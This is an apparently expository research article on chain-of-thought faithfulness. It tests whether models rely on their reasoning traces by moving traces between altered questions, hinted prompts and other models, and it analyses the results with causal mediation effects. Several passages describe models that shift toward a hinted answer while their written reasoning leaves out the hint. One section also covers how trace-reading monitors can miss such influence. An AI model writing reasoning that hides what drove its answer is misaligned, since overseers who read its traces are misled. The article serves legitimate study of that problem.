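# Transplanting reasoning traces from altered questions, biased prompts and other models

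## What a transplanted reasoning trace is and what it is meant to test

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question. The trace looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. One way to test whether the answer depends on the trace is to give the model reasoning that it did not write for that question and see what it answers. Moving a trace into a new setting like this is called a transplant. The question, prompt or model that the trace comes from is the donor, and the model that has to answer is the receiver.

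*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) includes the question of whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The ordinary trace describes Poseidon as the Greek god of the sea, earthquakes and horses and Vulcan as the Roman god of fire and the forge, and concludes that they represent different things, so the answer is no. The experimenter replaces that trace with one that GPT-4 wrote for a different question, whether Poseidon is similar to Neptune. The new trace describes two sea gods with much the same role and leads to a yes, while the question still names Vulcan. If the receiving model switches from no to yes, the written reasoning changed the answer, because everything else stayed the same. If the answer stays no, the result is harder to interpret. Perhaps the trace had no influence, or perhaps the model processed it but didn't follow it because it didn't match the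 question, since it never mentions Vulcan.

### How foreign text comes to stand as the model's own

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it computes each token from everything that stands before it. That preceding text is the context: the instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, and whatever the model has written so far. Answering with a trace therefore has two stages. In a notation close to that of Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a model with parameters $\theta$ first samples a trace $c$ given the question $q$, then an answer $a$ given both:

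$$c \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q), \qquad a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, c)$$

A transplant replaces the first stage and leaves the second unchanged. The donor supplies a different trace $c'$, and the receiver samples its answer from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, c')$.

Nothing in the second stage records who wrote the trace. The network computes the same internal states for a given string of tokens whether it sampled them itself or an experimenter pasted them in. Text counts as the model's own because of its position. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and reasoning models also write their trace between an opening and a closing thinking tag. A transplanted trace goes after the opening tag, where the model's own reasoning normally appears, and the model continues from it accordingly. "Treating it as its own" means only this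 here. The wording may still be very unlike anything the receiver would have produced at that point (off-policy), and that can change how the receiver continues.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) build their prompts this way in *Thought Branches*. They give the model the question, an opening thinking tag and the first sentences of the donor trace, and the model continues from there. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used an older layout in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, with a model that had no separate thinking section. They put the trace in the assistant's turn, after the words "Let's think step by step", and followed it with a user's turn asking for the single most likely answer. Writing the start of the model's reply for it is called prefilling. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes it as ending a request with a message in the assistant role,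 so that the response continues directly from that message.

### Reliance and faithfulness

A transplant tests reliance, meaning that the answer depends causally on the content of the trace. Faithfulness is the stronger claim that the trace reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, in which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Reliance and faithfulness can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse.

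A model can rely on a reasoning trace that is not faithful. For example, a multiple-choice question might come with a remark that a professor favours option B. The model writes several sentences about the merits of the options, leans towards B, and picks it without ever mentioning the professor. Macar and colleagues collected traces of this sort and placed them after the same questions with the remark removed. The hinted answer became more frequent, so the text of the trace was affecting the answer. The trace was still a defective explanation of the original choice, because it left out the professor.

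Conversely, a trace can be accurate without affecting the answer. Suppose a model can retrieve the capital of France in one step, and its trace reads "I recall this directly, it is Paris". The sentence is accurate, but deleting or replacing it would not change the answer. Lanham and colleagues likewise say that post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is fixed, can be faithful, and that reasoning which shapes the answer can be unfaithful. They add that reasoning which shapes the answer has fewer ways of being unfaithful. Evidence that a model relies on its trace therefore seems to support the trace's faithfulness without proving it.

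Papers do not consistently distinguish "faithfulness" from "reliance". Paul and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps to reach a correct answer, which is close to reliance but also requires the answer to be correct. Comparing different papers' claims that a model is "unfaithful" therefore requires checking what the experimenters changed and what they measured.

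### Two earlier methods

Two approaches from 2023 came before the transplant. In one, published in May, Turpin and colleagues biased prompts towards a particular answer and checked whether the trace mentioned the bias. The models shifted their answers, but their reasoning left out the cause. This is quite direct evidence against faithfulness. But because the method doesn't alter the trace, it can't show whether the bias affected the answer through the written reasoning or independently of it.

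In July 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the trace itself. They sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tests. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards. In one experiment, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, asked the model for an answer each time, and measured how often it matched the answer given after the complete trace. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the grade-school science tests ARC Easy and ARC Challenge and on OpenBookQA, another science test. It did so more than 60% of the time on AQuA, which consists of algebra word problems.

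A model can evidently depend on its reasoning trace even when reasoning barely improves its accuracy. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, accuracy rose only from 42% to 43% when the model reasoned first, yet the model depended on the trace more there than on any other task except AQuA, where accuracy rose from 28% to 43%.

In a second experiment, Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. The ranking of the tests was almost the same. They also replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased it, which left performance about the same. So neither the extra computation nor the exact phrasing seemed to explain the benefit of reasoning.

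Their worked example of an added mistake also shows why one might want a different intervention. The problem states that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. The corrupted trace changes 24% to 20%, and the model calculates 6%, which is not among the five options, then chooses 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have given the original answer, and the experiment would have recorded no effect from the mistake even though the model had used it in the calculation.

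A whole trace from a well-chosen donor avoids this because it leads to an alternative answer that the experimenter knows in advance. The experimenter can then measure the adoption rate, which is the share of runs in which the receiver gives the answer that the transplanted trace leads to. This is more informative than the share of runs in which the answer changed at all. A complete trace also has no broken-off end or planted error for the model to repair. Repair complicates this kind of work, and Macar and colleagues point out that models may restate a step after an experimenter removes it, or negate an earlier one.

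Swapping whole traces also fills the gap in the biased-prompt method. An experimenter can put the trace from the biased prompt after a clean prompt, or a trace from a clean prompt after the biased one. This separates the bias's effect on the answer through the trace (the indirect effect) from its effect that bypasses the trace (the direct effect).

The Neptune trace is coherent but does not fit a question about Vulcan, so a receiver that disregards it may be reasoning well. Complete traces also tend to end by stating their answer, which the receiver can copy without using the argument. A high adoption rate may then show reliance on that one sentence rather than on the reasoning.

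### Three kinds of donor

Experimenters have taken traces from three places, and the choice decides what the result is about.

When the donor is an altered question, as in the Poseidon case, the question changes and the style of prompt stays the same. The trace is sound reasoning about different facts, and the experiment tests whether the receiver's answer follows those facts or its own question. When the donor is a biased prompt, the question stays the same but the text around it changes, for instance by adding the professor's opinion. The trace discusses the right question and options, but something absent from the receiver's prompt has biased it. When the donor is another model, the question and prompt can both stay the same. The trace may then differ in knowledge, in skill or only in style, and it is not obvious which of these the receiver responds to.

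An experiment can also change two of these at once. When Paul and colleagues tested models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, they supplied traces written by GPT-4 for both the original and the altered question. A small model that fails to follow the altered trace might be insensitive to written reasoning in general, or only to reasoning in GPT-4's style.

### Where such experiments can run

These experiments require the experimenter to write into the place where the model's reasoning goes. This is possible with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the experimenter assembles the entire input, including the thinking tags. Macar and colleagues used one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, for their work on hints. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are also open-weight, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes their raw trace as meant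 for analysis and safety research. Anyone who handles the tokens directly has to reproduce these models' chat format, called harmony. At least one hosted service also accepts inserted reasoning. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists a beta field for a chain of thought in the last assistant message.

Access to some closed models has narrowed. Earlier Claude models accepted prefilled text, but not in combination with extended thinking, the mode in which they wrote a trace, according to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*. Claude 4.6 and later models reject a prefilled final assistant turn, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. The interface also never returns the raw trace. It returns either a summary that a separate model writes or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that users pass back unchanged on the next turn.

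On Anthropic's newest models, a check prevents users from transplanting the encrypted copy of a trace without reading it. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, explains that the interface compares the system prompt, tools and messages before a returned block of reasoning with those that originally preceded it. If anything differs, as it does when an old trace is put after a new question, the interface rejects the request or, if the user prefers, drops the block. Anthropic's stated purpose is to stop users from replaying reasoning under other, possibly adversarial instructions. An Anthropic help article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, adds a commercial and safety motive, which is to protect against distillation, in which outsiders extract a model's reasoning to train their own model. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus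 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers accounts created since August 31, 2026.

OpenAI and Google hide the trace in much the same way. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes summaries that are provided in place of the raw reasoning tokens, and encrypted items that carry the reasoning from one request to the next. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an optional summary and an encrypted signature, and tells developers who manage the conversation themselves to resend these blocks exactly as received. A summary is a poor donor because its wording differs from that of the original reasoning.

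Outsiders can still use something like the 2023 layout, putting the donor trace into an earlier, finished assistant turn and asking for the answer in a new user turn. This is a weaker test than it used to be, because the donor trace is in the visible conversation rather than the model's reasoning, and several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, do not let the user switch thinking off. The receiver can write its own trace before it answers, which the experimenter sees only in summary, and the answer may follow that trace instead of the transplanted one. For now, only the developers of these models can run a clean transplant on them.

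## The four combinations of question and trace, and the effects computed from them

An experiment that alters the input has two prompts and two traces, which makes four combinations. Take a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as the professor's remark in favour of option B. The model writes one trace after the plain question and another after the hinted one. The experimenter can put either trace after either prompt, have the model answer at once, and record the probability that it picks B. The probabilities in this table are invented:

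| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the hint** | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **Prompt with the hint** | 0.25 | 0.90 |

In the cells with 0.10 and 0.90, the model answers from the trace it wrote for that prompt, so these cells occur naturally. The other two, the crossed cells, require transplanting a trace.

The same table works for an altered question. In the Poseidon example, the rows would be the Vulcan and Neptune questions, the columns would be the traces written for each, and the entries would be the probability of a yes. When the trace comes from another model and the prompt stays the same, the table has only one row, so the experiment can measure the effect of changing the trace but not a direct effect of changing the prompt.

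### Total, direct and indirect effect

Let $P(i,t)$ be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees prompt $i$ and a trace written for prompt $t$, where 0 means no hint and 1 means a hint. The 0.60 cell is then $P(0,1)$. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, defined three effects relative to a reference condition. With the unhinted prompt as the reference, they are:

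$$\text{Total effect} = P(1,1) - P(0,0) = 0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$$

$$\text{Direct effect} = P(1,0) - P(0,0) = 0.25 - 0.10 = 0.15$$

$$\text{Indirect effect} = P(0,1) - P(0,0) = 0.60 - 0.10 = 0.50$$

The total effect is the hint's effect in ordinary use. Changing only the prompt gives the direct effect, and changing only the trace gives the indirect effect.

Pearl explains why the indirect effect needs a roundabout definition. Suppose a drug causes headaches, so patients on it take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Holding the aspirin constant isolates the drug's direct effect, but no variable can be held constant to block the direct effect and leave only the effect that runs through aspirin. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on it. In a transplant, the hint corresponds to the drug and the trace to the aspirin.

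Pearl calls these effects natural because the aspirin stays at a level the patient would have chosen. A controlled direct effect instead fixes one dose for everybody, similar to putting the same handwritten trace after both prompts. The two effects can differ, for example if a patient takes aspirin only while on the drug and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is then zero, but its controlled direct effect at a dose of two tablets is not.

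Pearl's definitions do not include a controlled indirect effect, but Paul and colleagues report one, meaning an effect measured with GPT-4's traces rather than the model's own. They compute their effects as losses of accuracy, so a positive value means that the swap made answers worse. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use the probability of the hinted answer, as in the table above.

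### The part that belongs to neither

The direct and indirect effects in the example add up to 0.65, which is 0.15 short of the total. The missing part is the interaction:

$$P(1,1) - P(1,0) - P(0,1) + P(0,0) = 0.90 - 0.25 - 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.15$$

Swapping in the hinted trace raises the probability of B by 0.50 when the hint is absent and by 0.65 when it is present, so the hint and the hinted trace together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

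Interaction can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

A trace could have this effect if it contained "the expert's choice holds up, so I'll go with that" but never named the option. After a plain question, the model can't tell which option the expert chose. After the hinted question with an unhinted trace, the model may follow the trace to another answer. Someone who ran only the plain question with the hinted trace would wrongly conclude that the trace had no influence, even though the hint changes the answer only when that trace is present.

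Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that an interaction of this sort can be informative in itself. They compare acid reflux with radiation. Damage to the oesophagus from reflux heals once the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only if the reflux continues. Radiation damages the gonads permanently, so infertility follows even if the radiation stops. Similarly, if the model still follows a trace's biased reasoning after the hint is removed, the bias is part of the indirect effect, but if it follows that reasoning only while the hint is present, the bias is part of the interaction.

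The interaction can also be negative. Suppose the hint alone and the hinted trace alone each raised the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.80, and both together raised it to 0.90. The direct and indirect effects would each be 0.70, but the total effect would be only 0.80, so the interaction would be −0.60. Either one alone would bring the probability within 0.20 of its maximum of 1, so adding the other couldn't raise it by another 0.70.

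Because of that ceiling, the size of the interaction also depends on the scale. In the original example, the odds of B are 1 to 9 with neither the hint nor its trace. The hint alone multiplies these odds by 3, and the hinted trace alone multiplies them by 13.5. If the two effects were independent on the odds scale, both together would multiply the odds by 40.5. They actually multiply them by 81, so there is still an interaction, by a factor of 2. If the probability of B with both had been 0.82 instead of 0.90, the interaction would have almost disappeared on the odds scale but would still have been 0.07 on the probability scale. A small interaction is therefore weak evidence that the hint and the trace reinforce each other.

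### Taking the hinted prompt as the reference

Nothing forces the experimenter to start from the unhinted prompt. One could start from the hinted prompt with its own trace, at 0.90, and take things away. Removing the hint and keeping the trace lowers the probability to 0.60, so the direct effect is now worth 0.30. Keeping the hint and swapping in the unhinted trace lowers it to 0.25, so the indirect effect is worth 0.65. (Both changes are negative, and the table gives their sizes.)

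| Reference | Direct | Indirect | Sum of the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The two effects now add up to more than the total, because both include the 0.15 of interaction. To make them add up to the total, one has to take the direct effect from one reference and the indirect effect from the other. Pearl proved this in general, and showed that in linear models the two effects from a single reference add up to the total. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) describes the two possible pairings. One combines a "pure" direct effect (0.15 here) with a "total" indirect effect (0.65), and the other combines a total direct effect (0.30) with a pure indirect effect (0.50). Computed from the same four numbers, the trace's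 share of the hint's influence is 81% under the first pairing and 63% under the second.

Some papers make this choice without pointing it out. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which changes one action of an AI agent and holds its later actions fixed, computes the mediated effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. In the hint example, that gives 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, which includes the interaction. The paper also warns that effects computed this way add up to the total by definition, so their sum can't confirm the result. An earlier version reported, as a check, that they added up to within about $5.55 \times 10^{-17}$, but the current version drops the figure because it tested only the computer's arithmetic.

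VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, avoids the choice by splitting the total effect into direct, pure indirect and interactive parts, which are 0.15, 0.50 and 0.15 in the example. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* expresses the interactive part by adding and subtracting the four cells in the same way as above. Reporting all four cells seems even better, since readers can then compute whichever split they need.

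Which indirect effect matters depends on the purpose. The 0.50 is relevant to whether reasoning written under a hint would mislead a model that never saw the hint, while the 0.65 measures how far clean reasoning would protect a model that does see it.

### Why the crossed cells can be run on a language model

In medicine, the two crossed cells are hard to fill. A trial can give the drug to some patients and withhold it from others, which fills the natural cells, and it can also assign the aspirin dose. But researchers still can't learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken on the drug. As Pearl points out, they would have to test the same people twice, with and without the drug, which is rarely feasible.

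Researchers therefore estimate the crossed cells using an assumption called cross-world independence. Under this assumption, a person's potential response to each dose of aspirin under one treatment is unrelated to the dose they would take under the other, usually among people with the same background characteristics. The assumption fails if, for example, patients who get the worst headaches take the most aspirin and also benefit least from it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that observed data carry no information about this relationship, so no trial can test the assumption directly. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) describes disputes over the assumption and over whether effects that depend on it are relevant to public health.

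With a language model, the experimenter can test the same subject twice, because the weights are the same in both runs and nothing carries over from the first run to the second. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2012) restates natural effects without counterfactuals, as a special case of treatments given one after another. A transplant fits that description well, because the experimenter sets the prompt and then the trace.

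Cross-world independence also holds by construction if the runs use separate random draws. Once the prompt and trace are fixed, the answer depends only on the probabilities the model computes from that text and on a new random draw. The model has no counterpart to the patient's hidden constitution that could link the trace it wrote to how it responds to that trace.

This also removes a distinction that matters in human studies. To avoid the crossed cells, some researchers estimate interventional effects, in which each patient receives a dose drawn at random from the doses people take under the other condition. Nabi and Benkeser object that doctors would rarely implement such a regime, and that the result need not describe how the treatment works. A language model draws its trace at random from a distribution every time it reasons, so the interventional and natural effects are the same for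 a single question. An experimenter who pooled the hinted traces and redistributed them across different questions would measure a different effect, because the question affects both the trace's content and the model's answer. The four cells should therefore come from one question at a time, and only the resulting effects should be averaged.

### Why one trace per prompt is too few

A model can write many different traces for the same prompt, so each cell is an average over traces. Writing $x_0$ for the plain prompt, $x_1$ for the hinted one and $a_h$ for the hinted answer, the crossed cell with the plain prompt is

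$$P(0,1) = \sum_c p(c \mid x_1)\, p(a_h \mid x_0, c)$$

where the sum runs over all the traces $c$ that the model might write. The first factor is the probability of the trace under the hint, and the second is the probability of the hinted answer when that trace follows the plain question. In practice, one samples a number of traces from the hinted prompt, transplants each of them and takes the mean.

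Suppose, to continue the invented example, that 60% of the traces written under the hint argue firmly for B and lead to B with probability 0.95 after the plain question. The other 40% argue for it weakly and lead to B with probability 0.075. The average is 0.60, but no single trace gives a probability near that. Sampling the answer 100 times from one trace would give a precise estimate of either 0.95 or 0.075. The standard error of the mean is about 0.14 with ten traces and about 0.04 with a hundred. When the answer is a single letter, the experimenter can read its probability directly from the model's output instead of sampling repeatedly, but this doesn't reduce the variation between traces.

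The choice of traces also matters. Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is inadequate for causal claims, and in their work on hints they sampled 100 continuations from each point where they cut a trace. But they chose one trace by hand for each of 40 questions, always one in which the model had given the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applies the method to 40 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 30 samples at each cut. It also uses only traces that reached the misleading answer without mentioning the cue.

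This selection suits the aim of both studies, which is to find out how the influence builds up along such traces. Pearl's indirect effect averages over every trace the model writes under the hint, including those that resist it, so this selection does not yield that effect. In the invented example, transplanting only the firm traces would give 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, which is more than the hint's total effect.

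Zaman and Srivastava mainly used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token and so writes one fixed trace per prompt. They average over many questions, which reduces the noise, but each question contributes only its greedy trace. If a hint strongly biases some of the traces the model could write for a question and does not affect others, the greedy trace shows only one of these outcomes.

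### What the text leaves behind

A transplant moves the words of a trace but not the activations, the intermediate results the model computed while writing it. These models are transformers, a type of network that turns each token into a vector and updates that vector through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention can add information from earlier tokens to the vector. When a model writes its trace after a hinted prompt, the activations at every word can therefore include information from the hint. Even at an innocuous phrase such as "considering these points", they might already encode that B is the suggested answer, and the model can use them when it answers.

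The transplant keeps the words of the trace but not the activations the model formed while writing it. The model reads those words after the plain question and computes new activations, which can contain nothing about the hint beyond what the words reveal. *Untangling the Mechanisms* (the medical study) therefore argues that any shift towards the misleading answer must come from information in the trace, because the hint is no longer in the prompt. But if the answer doesn't shift, the hint may still have influenced the original answer through activations the model formed while reasoning.

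There is some evidence that activations do hold such information. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that contained none of the hint's words, such as "Stanford" or "professor", and applied the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they point to most strongly. Words from the hint were among the top five at some positions near the word "answer", at transition words such as "however", and at the numbers that introduce reasoning steps. They searched for such positions, so the examples don't show how common they are. They also acknowledge that the logit lens can't show whether the model uses this information.

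Influence of this kind counts as direct in the four-cell table. When the unhinted trace follows the hinted prompt, the model recomputes the activations at the trace's positions with the hint in its context, and any effect the hint has on the answer through those activations is part of the 0.15. Likewise, the fall from 0.90 to 0.60 when the hint is removed but its trace is kept includes the loss of any influence those activations carried. "Direct" influence is therefore any influence that did not pass through the wording of the trace, and it may include influence that passed through computation the model did while writing the trace.

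Activation patching measures the effect of a model's internal activations, which a transplant of text discards. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) copies the activation of one model component from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and records how the output changes. This is also an indirect effect, but the mediator is an internal state rather than text. With an open-weight model, one could transplant the activations of a hinted trace along with its words, and some of the effect that the table counts as direct would then count as indirect.

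The choice between them depends on the question being asked. A person who monitors a model by reading its traces sees only the text, so the text is the right mediator for judging how much of the hint's influence passes through what that person can read. But a text-only transplant can miss part of the influence that the reasoning phase as a whole has on the answer, so a small indirect effect doesn't prove that the model had settled on its answer before it began to write.

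## Taking the trace from an altered question

To take a trace from an altered question, an experimenter needs a second question that closely resembles the first but has a different answer. In a paper that first appeared in February 2024, Paul and colleagues made such pairs for three tasks. They used 500 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that each take several facts to answer, 300 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and 175 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect from Causal Understanding.

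For StrategyQA and Causal Understanding, they gave GPT-4 a question with its correct answer and two worked examples, and asked for a counterfactual question, one with the opposite answer. They picked the instruction at random from several versions each time, because wording can affect what a model writes. They read the rewrites and discarded the invalid or poor ones. For GSM8K, they replaced the numbers in each problem automatically. Finally, they prompted a model with "Let's think step by step" to write a trace for each version of the question.

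In the Poseidon item, the receiver answers the Vulcan question once after the Vulcan trace and once after the Neptune trace. Paul and colleagues mark each answer right or wrong. They define the indirect effect as the accuracy after the original traces minus the accuracy after the altered ones, in percentage points.

### Results for GPT-4 and ChatGPT

These results come from 2023 models, so they are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 and ChatGPT each wrote their own traces for both versions of the question. The last column of this table gives each model's accuracy, as listed in the paper, minus the effect.

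| Receiver | Task | Accuracy with own trace | Indirect effect | Accuracy with altered trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | StrategyQA | 93.5 | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| ChatGPT | StrategyQA | 69.2 | 15.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 81.1 | 21.0 | 60.1 |
| ChatGPT | GSM8K | 70.1 | 56.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4 | Causal Understanding | 72.5 | 29.1 | 43.4 |
| ChatGPT | Causal Understanding | 58.8 | 21.1 | 37.7 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reasons better over the written steps on StrategyQA and Causal Understanding. The last column makes this doubtful for StrategyQA, because both models ended up at about 54% accuracy, and GPT-4's accuracy fell further mainly because it started higher.

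The quality of the altered traces also limits the effect. If ChatGPT was as accurate on the altered StrategyQA questions as on the originals, about 31% of its altered traces led to the wrong answer for the altered question, which is the right answer for the original. ChatGPT would then have scored 31% even if it had followed every altered trace, so the largest possible effect was 38 points. The corresponding maximum for GPT-4 is 87 points. The measured effects were 15.3 points for ChatGPT and 40.0 for GPT-4, or 40% and 46% of their maximums, so the gap between the models is much smaller relative to what was possible.

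On GSM8K, the difference between the models is too large to explain this way. Paul and colleagues looked at GPT-4's outputs and saw that it treated the inserted steps as incorrect and then wrote correct ones. This is understandable, because a question that mentions 6 trays plainly conflicts with a trace that calculates with 9. They don't say how often GPT-4 made such corrections, but it had to process the steps to correct them, so the low effect is poor evidence that it ignored the trace.

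They also write that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time after an altered trace. The figure matches the mean of GPT-4's three effects, so it is probably an average drop in accuracy. The share of answers that changed may be higher, because answers that went from wrong to right when the altered trace replaced GPT-4's own would offset answers that went from right to wrong.

### Results with traces written by GPT-4

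Paul and colleagues also gave twelve models traces that GPT-4 had written for both versions of each question. The table shows the indirect effects for eight of these models. Base models have only learned to predict text, instruction-tuned models have also trained on instructions paired with good responses, and RLHF models have trained on human ratings of their responses.

| Receiver | Training | StrategyQA | GSM8K | Causal Understanding |
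|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Base | 24.5 | 27.5 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | RLHF | 8.4 | 1.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 21.2 | 25.1 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | Instruction-tuned | 31.6 | 35.5 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | Base | 26.6 | 57.2 | 8.0 |
| Stable Vicuna-13B | RLHF | 3.5 | 45.1 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT | RLHF | 2.6 | 57.8 | 4.6 |
| Flan-T5-11B | Instruction-tuned, with traces | 36.9 | 31.2 | 7.4 |

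Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may discourage faithful reasoning. The evidence is mixed. The chat version of LLaMA-2-7B has much smaller effects than the base version, which supports the suggestion, but ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna have large effects on GSM8K.

The effects on Causal Understanding are small for every receiver, which Paul and colleagues attribute to the models answering almost at random. Errors in the traces may also contribute, since human judges rated only 65% of GPT-4's traces as correct on Causal Understanding, compared with 94% on StrategyQA and 82% on GSM8K. If a trace led to the right answer exactly when the judges rated it correct, a receiver that followed every trace would score 65% with the original traces and 35% with the altered ones, an effect of only 30 points.

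ChatGPT's results also depend on which model wrote the traces. On StrategyQA, its effect was 15.3 with its own traces but only 2.6 with GPT-4's, and on Causal Understanding it fell from 21.1 to 4.6. On GSM8K, it hardly changed, from 56.3 to 57.8. LLaMA-2-70B's effect on StrategyQA rose from 12.1 with its own traces to 24.1 with GPT-4's. Paul and colleagues note that the 70-billion-parameter models did not write coherent reasoning without worked examples, so replacing their traces with GPT-4's probably also improved the reasoning.

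Paul and colleagues call these effects "controlled", but GPT-4 wrote a different trace for each version of the question, so the trace is not held fixed as it would be in Pearl's controlled effects. The effects that the paper calls "natural" differ from these only in who wrote the traces, so "controlled" does not mean "with fewer confounders" here.

Small differences between models are not very reliable, because the paper reports the effect for LLaMA-3-70B on StrategyQA with GPT-4's traces as 26.6 in its main results and 23.1 in its appendix.

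### Longer problems

Paul and colleagues also grouped the GSM8K problems by number of reasoning steps. For LLaMA-3-70B, the effect fell from 66.9 on two-step problems to 50.3, 43.2, 41.8 and 37.5 on problems with three to six steps, and to 0 on those with seven. For ChatGPT, the effects for the same step counts were 65.6, 53.9, 61.2, 55, 21 and 25. They conclude that models are less faithful to longer reasoning.

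The effect could also fall with length simply because models tend to solve fewer long problems, and a model can only lose accuracy on problems it would otherwise solve. This could happen even if the model followed the altered traces equally often at every length. The accuracy for each length would settle this, but the comparison lists only the effects. The values of 0 and 25 for seven steps also probably come from very few problems, since there were only 300 in total.

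### Lost accuracy and adoption

A drop in accuracy does not show which wrong answers the receiver gave. Suppose the receiver is asked about a baker who fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 20, which leaves 28. The trace comes from an altered problem with 9 trays, which leaves 52. A receiver that answers 52 has adopted the trace's answer, and one that answers 28 has kept to its own question. One that answers 34 has done neither, and the conflicting numbers may simply have confused it. Both 52 and 34 are wrong, so they lower accuracy equally.

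Two receivers that behave very differently can therefore get the same score. For example, each might solve 80 of 100 problems with its own trace and 40 with the altered one. On the 40 problems they no longer solve, one might give the altered trace's answer 38 times and the other only twice. Both have an indirect effect of 40, but only the first shows much sign of relying on the trace's content.

Adoption of the trace's answer is harder to detect on yes-or-no questions, because the only wrong answer is the one the altered trace leads to. A receiver that guesses at random will give that answer about half the time. The 54% that GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored on StrategyQA could mean that they followed nearly half of the altered traces, or that the mismatched traces made them guess. Accuracy well below 50% is better evidence of adoption. On Causal Understanding, ChatGPT's 37.7% is about three standard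 errors below chance for 175 questions, while GPT-4's 43.4% is less than two standard errors below.

It's better to report three shares: how often the receiver gives the answer to its own question, the trace's answer, or some other answer. The experimenter should also report separately the questions where the receiver's own trace already led to the altered trace's answer. If the receiver answers yes to the Vulcan question after its own trace, a yes after the Neptune trace isn't evidence that it followed the Neptune trace.

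### Which answer counts as right

The direct effect raises another problem with accuracy. Paul and colleagues measure this effect by changing the question and keeping the original trace, so the receiver might see the Neptune question followed by the Vulcan trace. A receiver that follows the trace answers no, which is correct under the answer key for the Vulcan question but wrong under the key for the Neptune question.

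The meaning of a high direct effect depends on the answer key. Under the original key, receivers lose accuracy when they answer the new question, so a high direct effect means that the question has a strong influence. Under the altered key, they lose accuracy when they follow the old trace, so a high direct effect means that the trace has a strong influence. Paul and colleagues take a high direct effect to show that the model emphasises the question over the reasoning, which fits the original key, but they do not state which key they used.

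ChatGPT's results on GSM8K suggest that the answers were scored with the original key. Altering the trace lowered its score by 56.3 points, so it seems to have followed the trace most of the time. Altering the question and keeping the old trace lowered its score by only 1.0 point. If the answers had been scored with the altered key, following the old trace should have lowered its score a great deal here too.

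Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by recording the probability of one fixed answer, such as "yes" in the Poseidon item, for all four combinations of question and trace. The effects then match Pearl's definitions.

### How to alter the question

A good alteration changes the answer but leaves as much of the trace as possible relevant to the original question. Replacing Vulcan with Neptune does this fairly well, because the answer switches from no to yes and the description of Poseidon applies to both questions.

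If the change to the question is too small, the answer stays the same. Replacing Vulcan with Hephaestus, his Greek counterpart, would leave the answer at no, so a receiver that followed the new trace perfectly would show no effect. If the change is too large, the trace is no longer relevant to the original question. A trace about whether a violin is similar to a viola also leads to a yes, but a receiver that answers yes to the Vulcan question after reading it has probably just copied the word.

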